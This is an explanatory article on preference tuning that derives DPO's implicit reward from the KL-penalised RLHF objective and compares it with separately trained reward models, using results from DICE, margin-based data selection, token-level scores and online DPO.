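# Separate reward models and DPO's implicit reward: consistency, cost and what happens when the two disagree

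## How a reward is learned from preference pairs, with and without a separate model

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By then the model can already produce fluent text and can usually follow instructions, and the aim is to make it give the responses that people like better. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and an optimisation procedure then shifts the model's probabilities towards the kind of response people pick.

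In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use preference pairs to fit a separate reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that a language model can train on the pairs directly, without the separate network, and that the resulting change in its probabilities is itself a reward. If they are right, a team that tunes with DPO also gets a way to score responses and doesn't need to train a reward model first. Researchers dispute how far this holds in practice, and the dispute is hard to follow without the algebra that links the two rewards.

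The policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the frozen model from which tuning starts, used to measure how far the policy has drifted. It is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example responses.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

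A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_c$) and the other rejected ($y_r$). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) tried something like marks out of ten instead, but found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. In its tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Ranking several responses at once makes pairs less work to collect. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

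Preference labels are noisy. Even after screening and training, the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A rule for turning comparisons into rewards therefore has to allow for the better response sometimes losing.

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item of strength 4 therefore beats an item of strength 1 in 80% of comparisons. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any real number, the probability becomes

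$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between two rewards is thus the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. A difference of zero means a coin toss.

To fit a reward to data, one looks for the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. This amounts to minimising the average of the negative log-likelihood over the pairs:

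$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the margin (chosen minus rejected) is 0, 0.13 when it is +2, and 2.13 when it is −2. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(\text{margin}))$, so pairs that the current reward ranks the wrong way round have a strong effect on training, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

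The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number per response can account for every comparison. If most annotators prefer A to B and B to C, the model has to rank A above C, and the odds of preferring A to C must equal the odds of preferring A to B multiplied by the odds of preferring B to C. The preferences of a group with mixed tastes need not follow this pattern. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair. Two-stage RLHF and standard DPO both rely on it, so its failings do not by themselves favour either.

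### Turning a language model into an explicit reward model

The loss above needs a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. A language model is already close to being such a function. It computes a vector, the hidden state, at each token (a word or piece of a word), and a final layer turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. To build an explicit reward model, engineers replace the final layer with a linear layer that has a single output, called the scalar head. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the hidden state has 1,280 entries, so the new head is little more than 1,280 weights with random starting values. All the other weights come from the language model, so the reward model starts with whatever that model has learned about language.

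The head normally takes the hidden state at the last token of the response, because these models process text from left to right and only the last position depends on the whole response. For each preference pair, training runs the network once on the prompt with the chosen response and once on the prompt with the rejected response, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the difference between the two scores. Lambert gives the core of this in three lines of code and says most of the difficulty is in preparing the data.

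In practice, an explicit reward model can easily overfit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when all the comparisons were shuffled into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because the pairs from one ranking share their responses. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. Their reward models then predicted the choices of labellers in the training group 72.4% of the time and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time, about as well as one labeller's choices predict another's. An explicit reward model also need not be the same size as the policy. The team used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout, even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable.

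### The KL-penalised objective and its optimum

Once the explicit reward model exists, two-stage RLHF freezes it and trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log-ratio $\ell_\pi(x,y)=\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the policy equals the reference policy and grows as they separate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that separation.

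Without the penalty, the policy would drift towards whatever text scores highest. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons to prevent this. The reward model was trained on responses from the original language model, so its scores are less trustworthy on text unlike those responses, a problem known as distribution shift. The penalty also keeps some variety in the output. In their style experiments it helped define the task, since annotators judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

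A language model generates text by choosing discrete tokens, so one cannot simply differentiate this objective through the generated text. Practitioners have typically used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them and makes a limited update. But the optimal policy for this objective has an exact formula, and DPO is derived from it.

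To find it, take one prompt and write the objective as a single expectation over responses from the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell_\pi(x,y)\big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ell_\pi(x,y)-r(x,y)/\beta\big].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

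$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is the partition function. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so only the KL divergence matters for the minimisation. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

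The formula starts from the reference policy and reweights each response according to its reward. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats this as Bayesian inference, where the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward serves as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. On this view, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates the posterior.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than $10^{352}$ sequences of 75 tokens, the length limit that Ziegler and colleagues set for summaries. They published the formula for $\pi^*$ in 2019, four years before DPO, and used it to estimate how much reward an ideal policy could reach. They did this by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them, but found the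 method impractical when the ideal policy was far from the original model.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula in the opposite direction. Instead of starting with a reward and asking for the best policy, they started with a policy and asked for which reward it would be the best. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),$$

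where $\ell_{\pi^*}$ is the same log-ratio as in the KL divergence, with $\pi^*$ as the policy. The intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses. Subtracting removes it:

$$r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)=\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_c)+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_r)-\beta\log Z(x)$$

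$$=\beta\,\big[\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_c)-\ell_{\pi^*}(x,y_r)\big].$$

What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can supply. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ (where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters), and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c)-\beta\,\ell_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

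This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with the scalar head's output replaced by the implicit reward, $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The implicit reward is positive when the response is more probable under $\pi_\theta$ than under the reference policy, and negative when it is less probable. The log-ratio gap is the bracketed difference in the derivation, with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and without the factor $\beta$. Multiplying this gap by $\beta$ gives the implicit margin, the counterpart of the explicit margin between a reward model's two scores.

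For each preference pair, DPO computes the log-probability of both responses under both the policy and the reference policy. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which language models already compute in ordinary training. DPO samples no new text and uses no reinforcement learning. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response.

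Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in the implicit form, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. In principle, then, the implicit form can express as much as a separate reward network. The theorem assumes an unrestricted policy, so it does not establish what a finite network learns from a finite set of pairs.

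### Why only margins are comparable

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Adding 100 to every score that an explicit reward model gives for one prompt changes no preference probability, because the 100 cancels in every difference. The optimal policy does not change either, because each response's weight and $Z(x)$ both grow by the factor $e^{100/\beta}$. Preference pairs can therefore determine a reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt, however many pairs one collects.

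An explicit reward model therefore has an arbitrary zero. The InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that demonstrations written by labellers scored 0 on average. DPO's implicit reward cannot be shifted this way, because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must sum to 1. Exactly one reward in each family of equivalent rewards meets this condition, and it is the one that the DPO form gives. It differs from any other reward in the family by an offset that varies from prompt to prompt and is hard to calculate.

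If an explicit reward model gives a response 2.3 and the implicit reward of the same response is −4.0, we can't tell from those two values whether the rewards agree. We can compare the explicit and implicit margins, meaning the differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Both margins are normally log odds, so they have the same unit. But some papers report the log-ratio gap without $\beta$, and we then have to multiply it back in. Some teams also rescale their reward model after fitting it, as Ziegler and colleagues did when they set its variance to 1. Adding a constant to a reward leaves the margins unchanged, but rescaling it changes every margin, and the margins are no longer log odds until we undo the rescaling.

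The constant also explains why the chosen response can become less probable during DPO training even as the loss falls. A preference pair constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so the loss still falls if the rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one, measured on a log scale. Lambert describes this as a common pattern. The lost probability may go to responses that don't appear in the data.

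### A worked example

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B. The odds are 4 to 1, so the reward margin is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives this margin, because the loss's slope with respect to the margin is $\sigma(\text{margin})-0.8$, which is zero exactly when the predicted preference is 80%. An explicit reward model that fits these labels might score A at 1.39 and B at 0, or A at 7.39 and B at 6, since both pairs differ by 1.39.

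Two-stage RLHF then turns the margin into a policy. Dividing the formula for $\pi^*(A\mid x)$ by that for $\pi^*(B\mid x)$ removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\times e^{1.39/\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the exponent is 13.9, so the odds of A over B grow by a factor of $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, relative to the reference policy. DPO gets the same result in one step. Its loss is lowest when the implicit margin is 1.39, which requires a log-ratio gap of $1.39/0.1=13.9$.

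A four-to-one (80%) majority among annotators thus becomes near-certainty in the policy. If the reference policy produced A and B equally often, the optimal policy would produce A about a million times as often as B. At $\beta=1$, it would produce A only four times as often. The change per token is small. If each response is 100 tokens long and the change spreads evenly, each token of A becomes about 7% more probable and each token of B about 7% less, and these 200 changes multiply to a factor of about a million.

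The exponent magnifies errors as well as preferences. If the 80% came from 16 of 20 annotators and one of those 16 had chosen differently, the share would be 75%, the margin $\ln 3$ and the factor $3^{10}$, or 59,049, which is about eighteen times smaller. The problem is worse in most datasets, which have only one label per pair. A single label amounts to a 100% preference, so the loss for that pair keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. Only generalization from similar pairs and early stopping can then keep the margin reasonable. Lambert notes that explicit reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data. The two routes may begin to differ here, because a scalar head and a ratio of response probabilities need not generalize from one pair to another in the same way.

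Researchers draw different conclusions from this common algebra. Some rely on the implicit reward alone. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) even uses it to rank a tuned model's new responses and build the next round of preference pairs. Others prefer a separate reward model because they think it handles noisy labels and unfamiliar prompts better, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion. Still others combine the two approaches by training an explicit reward model and using its margins in a DPO-style loss for the policy, as in REBEL, one of the variants that Lambert lists.

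## The case for using the policy's own implicit reward

Developers who score responses with the implicit reward alone treat it as a reward model in its own right. They rely on a theorem that, for any reward a separate network could learn from preference pairs, some policy already encodes it. They have since found uses for the implicit reward beyond the training run that produced it.

### The representation theorem

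Rafailov and colleagues state the theorem for the Plackett-Luce models, a family that covers rankings of any length and has Bradley-Terry as its two-response case. It has two conditions: the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and $\beta$ is greater than zero. Then every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

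for some policy $\pi$.

To prove the theorem, we subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$. The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward belongs to the same class as $r$. The formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ shows that the new reward equals $\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The policy in the theorem is therefore the one that two-stage RLHF would reach with $r$ if it optimised perfectly.

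Each class contains the implicit reward of only one policy. Suppose the implicit rewards of $\pi$ and $\pi'$ were in the same class. They would differ by some $f(x)$, so $\pi'(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Summing both sides over all responses gives $1=e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so $f(x)=0$ and the policies are the same.

The conditions are easy to meet. Language models give every token a nonzero probability, and nobody runs DPO with $\beta$ at zero, where every implicit reward would be zero. Advocates conclude that DPO can represent every policy RLHF could have reached, even without a separate reward network. They are right, but the theorem does not cover which of those policies training finds.

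### A policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

In two-stage RLHF the reward model and the policy are separate networks, and they can come apart. PPO may stop short of the optimum, or it may find responses that the frozen reward model overrates. With an implicit reward there is no such gap. Let $\pi$ be any policy, let $r_\pi=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be its implicit reward, and let $q$ be a rival policy that tries to do better on the KL-penalised objective. For each prompt, $q$ achieves

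$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[r_\pi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is zero when $q=\pi$ and negative otherwise, so no other policy does better. At every step of DPO training, the policy is exactly optimal for the implicit reward at that step. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) count this among the method's advantages in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They argue that explicit reward models suffer from distribution shift, while the implicit reward stays aligned with the policy throughout training.

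The identity holds for every policy, though, so it cannot show that the reward is right. Suppose the reference policy produces responses A and B equally often and DPO moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. At $\beta=0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.059 for A and −0.161 for B, and the policy is optimal for them. If the labels in the training data were swapped, the policy would move to 90% B, the two rewards would swap, and the policy would still be optimal for them. Before DPO training, the policy equals the reference, so its implicit reward is zero everywhere, and it is optimal for that reward too. Distribution shift also remains a problem, because the training pairs cover only a few responses and the implicit reward of all the others depends on how the network generalises.

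The identity also makes it harder to see how the reward could be reused. If a tuned policy is already optimal for its own implicit reward, optimising it further against that reward, with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$, should not change it.

### Scoring new responses and training again

Rafailov and colleagues had asked in 2023 whether a DPO policy could label responses for its own further training. Chen and colleagues tried it, and got round the identity by changing the reference policy. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO. They used two, Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B model, both tuned on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 pairs. (They describe its labels as human, but Qi and colleagues class them as synthetic, the product of automatic scoring.) Each round of DICE then goes as follows:

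1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Give each response its implicit reward, with the policy from the round before as the reference. In the first round this is the original supervised model.
3. Subtract a penalty for length, then label the highest-scoring response chosen and the lowest-scoring one rejected.
4. Mix in some of the original preference pairs, which Chen and colleagues call experience replay.
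5. Run DPO for 300 steps on about 9,600 pairs, with the current policy as both the starting point and the new reference.

By the algebra from the previous section, if the new labels exactly followed the implicit reward's Bradley-Terry probabilities, the next optimum would be proportional to $\pi\times(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the old reference. In the example above, odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A would become 81 to 1. Roughly, then, a round moves the policy further in the direction it has already moved. The real procedure probably moves it further still, because it uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 samples and treats the label as certain.

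Step 3 turned out to matter a great deal. With the raw implicit reward, the chosen response in Zephyr's first round was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues replaced the reward with

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\alpha\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the length in characters, and searched for the $\alpha$ that brought the average difference closest to zero. A value of 0.023 reduced it to −21. The search is cheap, since each new $\alpha$ only means ranking the same samples again.

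Chen and colleagues measured the results mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Over two rounds, the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7% for Zephyr, and from 18.2% to 25.1% and then 27.6% for Llama. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries with a different judge, Llama's score rose from 22.3% to 39.1%. This is a useful check because they had tuned their settings on AlpacaEval 2.

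Further DPO on the original pairs helped Llama much less than DICE did (21.0% after two rounds), and Zephyr fell to 5.0%. Another baseline kept the fresh samples but prompted the model to score its own responses out of five. It ended at 21.8% for Llama and 14.1% for Zephyr. So fresh samples alone can't account for DICE's lead, and the implicit reward seems to have given better labels than the model's prompted scores did. But scores out of five are coarse, and Chen and colleagues suspect that they separate good responses poorly.

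The new pairs also helped when Chen and colleagues trained on them with three other preference losses, though less than with DPO. When they ran PPO against Zephyr's implicit reward, the length-controlled win rate rose only from 12.7% to 13.3% and the raw win rate fell, although they did not tune PPO much.

### Whether self-labelling repeats the policy's errors

DICE may reinforce the policy's mistakes, because the policy scores its own responses. If it wrongly favours some kind of response, that kind gets a high implicit reward, appears among the chosen responses and becomes even more probable. A preference of 9 to 1 grows to 81 to 1 whether or not it is correct. Chen and colleagues ran several tests relevant to this problem, with mixed results.

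Length is the clearest example of a bias that the loop amplifies. With no length penalty and no original pairs mixed in, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate reached only 13.3%, barely above where it started, and its answers averaged 2,570 characters. The penalty alone raised the win rate to 18.9%, but doubling the penalty cut the answers to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. The loop worked only after the researchers removed the bias. They knew to look for it because earlier work had documented it, so a bias that nobody has described yet would go uncorrected.

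GPT-4o judged 500 pairs from Zephyr's first round as a check on the labels. The implicit reward agreed with it on 69.8% of them, more often than an explicit reward model trained on the same data did. GPT-4o would still reverse about three in ten of the implicit reward's labels. Mistakes at that rate may do little harm if they are scattered, because they partly cancel over thousands of pairs, but mistakes that all lean the same way, as with length, do not cancel.

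Mixing in original pairs should help if the policy's own labels were making it worse, and it did help modestly. Zephyr did best with half the data from the original set, scoring 20.7%, compared with 18.9% with none. Llama did best with only a tenth, which raised its score by less than a point. For both models, most of the improvement came from the self-labelled pairs.

A third round undid much of the gain. Zephyr dropped from 20.7% to 14.0% and Llama from 27.6% to 20.6%, both below their scores after round one. Chen and colleagues suspect that their fixed set of prompts caused the drop, and note that other self-training methods also stall at about this point. Accumulating error would produce the same drop, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. This evidence justifies the worry for a loop that keeps running, but much less for one or two rounds with a length correction.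 Both models are also small and old, and another language model made every judgment, so the exact numbers are not a reliable forecast for current systems.

### Choosing pairs by their implicit margin

The implicit reward can be useful without supplying any labels. Qi and colleagues use it to decide which existing preference pairs to train on, and leave the labels as they are. If the scoring model is wrong about a pair, the error leads to a poor choice of training example but adds no false label to the data.

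One method uses a preference-tuned model and its supervised predecessor to compute the implicit margin of every pair in a dataset, then trains a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. The rationale is that the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss gives these pairs more weight in the DPO gradient. A pair's weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to about 0.02 at a margin of 4.

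That weight depends on the margin under the model being trained, but Qi and colleagues take the margins from another model, so the argument applies to their method only if models broadly agree on which pairs are hard. They tested this by repeating the selection with scoring models from three families, and the resulting reward models scored within about one percentage point of one another.

A second complication is that they sort by the signed margin, so pairs where the scoring model prefers the rejected response come first. Some of these are hard cases and some are presumably labelling mistakes, and the margin alone doesn't distinguish them.

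They tested the selection in two ways. First, they trained explicit reward models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs. Second, they ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives both results as percentages. SHP has human labels, and the other three datasets have synthetic ones.

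| Dataset | Reward model, selected 10% | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, all pairs | DPO, selected 10% | DPO, random 10% | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected tenth beats a random tenth in every row, which is good evidence that the implicit margin carries information about a pair's value. The comparison with the full dataset is closer, but for DPO the selected pairs match or beat it, and cut total running time on Skywork by about a third. Part of the Skywork gain must come from training on less data, since a random tenth beats the full set there too.

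Reward models trained on the full set beat those trained on the subset on three of the four datasets. Qi and colleagues say that their subset wins in over 67.5% of cases, but in their reward-model results it wins 11 of the 20 comparisons, counting the four RewardBench categories and the total. Its losses cluster in reasoning, where it trails the full set on all four datasets (61.4% to 83.5% on Skywork) and a random tenth of the data on three. A team that cares mainly about mathematics or code has reason to be wary of this filter.

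### Scores for parts of a response

A standard scalar head gives one number for a finished response. The implicit reward can be split up, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Each term is a score for one token, and the sum of the first $t$ terms is a score for the response so far. In a long mathematical solution, these scores might show where the argument went wrong without paying annotators to mark each step. The scores also cover tokens the policy did not pick, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token.

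At the exact optimum these partial scores have a clear meaning. Take the formula for $\pi^*$ and add up the probabilities of all responses that begin with some prefix $s$. The result is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s\mid x)}=V(s)-V(x),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid s\big].$$

The soft value $V(s)$ is a kind of average reward over the ways the reference policy might finish the response from $s$, weighted towards the better ones. A token's score is how much it changes the soft value, which is what a token-level score should measure.

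Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that ordinary training does not produce scores with this meaning. The loss depends only on the sum of the scores over the complete response. If a solution has three steps, scores of 1, 1 and 1 give the same loss as scores of 4, −3 and 2. Using the scores to find a faulty step therefore relies on a split that training did not determine. Gao and colleagues call this a train-inference mismatch. Unlimited data would remove it, because the probabilities of all complete responses determine the probability of every next token, but real datasets cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

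Their remedy keeps the log-ratio but trains it on problems with checkable answers, so solutions are labelled right or wrong rather than chosen or rejected. They sample a solution, check its final answer and label every prefix with the result. A prefix's score is its cumulative log-ratio times $\beta$, divided by the number of tokens so far. Training pushes this score above a threshold for solutions with a correct final answer and below the negative of that threshold for the rest. A sound opening in a failed solution therefore gets a negative label. Over many samples, however, prefixes that usually lead to a correct answer get mostly positive labels, and the score comes to reflect the chance of success from that point on.

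The prefix-trained version scored higher on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the mistake in a mathematical solution, and the difference was larger for the smaller model. With Qwen3 0.6B, an implicit reward trained by DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions had an F1 score of 27.8 out of 100, and the prefix-trained version had 39.1. With Qwen3 8B, the scores were 42.4 and 45.6. The two 8B versions were about equal at picking the best of several complete solutions, at 46.7% and 46.8%. The mismatch would lead one to expect this pattern of reliable totals and unreliable parts. However, some of the gap on ProcessBench may come from its solutions having a different format from the ones in training.

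The partial scores also supplemented a reward for correct final answers in reinforcement learning. Scores from the DPO-trained reward lowered average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks for two of four models and raised it for the other two. Prefix-trained scores raised it for all four, from 33.5% to 36.3% for Qwen3 8B but by only 0.1 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Gao and colleagues kept retraining the reward as the policy changed. Without rebalancing the right and wrong examples, the reward's accuracy soon fell to near chance.

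Even after the repair, the score of a single token predicts very little. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 candidate next tokens, completed the solution once from each, and found a correlation of 0.02 between a token's score and a correct final answer. The value of the whole prefix was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A single completion is a noisy test of a token, so 0.02 probably understates the link, but for now it is safer to score steps or prefixes than single tokens.

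## The case for training a separate reward model first

A separate reward model lets a team test the scorer before any policy trains on it and use it again for the next policy. The team can also choose the scorer's size, architecture and training data freely, whereas DPO's implicit reward comes from the probabilities of two language models and so shares all three with the policy. Advocates of a separate reward model can make this case while accepting all the algebra behind DPO.

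### Size, data and architecture

A reward model can be much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a Mistral model that Snorkel tuned with a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model. The tuned model reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, above the 22.9% of Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct.

Dong and colleagues trained their own reward model on all the open preference datasets they had collected, including pairs on coding, mathematics and safety. With a separate reward model, this data affects only the scores. DPO could train on the same data, but every pair would then change the policy as well, even if the responses were unlike anything the policy writes.

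The scalar head is also optional. Dong and colleagues trained a second model that takes both responses at once, labelled A and B, and outputs a letter, with the probability of "A" relative to "B" giving the predicted preference. On reasoning pairs it was right 94.7% of the time, against 86.4% for the scalar model. They still used the scalar model for training, partly because ranking with it takes less computation. Sixteen responses need 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Other teams use a generative reward model, which can write out its reasoning before it gives a score. *G-Core* (2025), which describes a system for running RLHF, notes that such reasoning can improve both the scorer's accuracy and the final policy. An implicit reward cannot include this step, because it is only a ratio of two probabilities for the finished response.

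### Testing the scorer and reusing it

An explicit reward model exists before the tuned policy does, so a team can check it for faults before training the policy. Dong and colleagues compared their reward model with UltraRM-13B, an older public one. UltraRM-13B ranked only 62.4% of the reasoning pairs correctly. Its scores also correlated more strongly with response length, averaging 0.19 over responses to 2,000 prompts, against 0.06 for the new model. Both weaknesses carried over to the policy trained with UltraRM-13B, which wrote answers about 14% longer and did slightly worse on school mathematics than the policy trained with the new model.

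Once trained, a reward model can score text from any source. The simplest use is best-of-$n$ sampling, also called rejection sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the team keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no further training and keeps the output close to the original policy, with a KL divergence of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 samples. A team can also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, as Meta did for Llama 2 alongside PPO, or use the scores to filter weak examples out of a dataset.

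An implicit reward can do these jobs too, and in DICE it agreed with GPT-4o more often than an explicit reward model trained on the same data did. The practical case for a separate model is therefore strongest when it has something the policy lacks, such as broader data or a better base model.

### One online round

Dong and colleagues used their reward model to label fresh responses while the policy trained. They began with Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and ran three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts:

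1. **Sample.** The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. (A lower temperature makes the output less random. The paper gives the number of responses as 8 in one place and 16 in another.)
2. **Score.** The reward model gives every response a number.
3. **Form pairs.** The response with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest score the rejected one. If the two are identical, the team drops the pair.
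4. **Update.** DPO trains the policy for two passes over the pairs from all rounds so far, at $\beta=0.1$. Training continues from the latest policy, but the reference policy is always the supervised model.

This loop uses both rewards. The explicit reward model supplies the labels, and the DPO loss then fits the implicit reward to them.

This method keeps the reference policy and the reward model fixed, whereas DICE takes a new reference policy each round, so its target moves further every time. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry probabilities, every round would have the same optimum, $\pi^*$, and new rounds would only bring the policy closer to it. In practice, as with DICE, training on only the best and worst samples can push the policy past $\pi^*$.

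The results depend heavily on the scorer. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate, the Arena-Hard score and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all as percentages.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Online, new reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |
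| Online, new reward model with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 78.8 |
| Online, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 78.9 |

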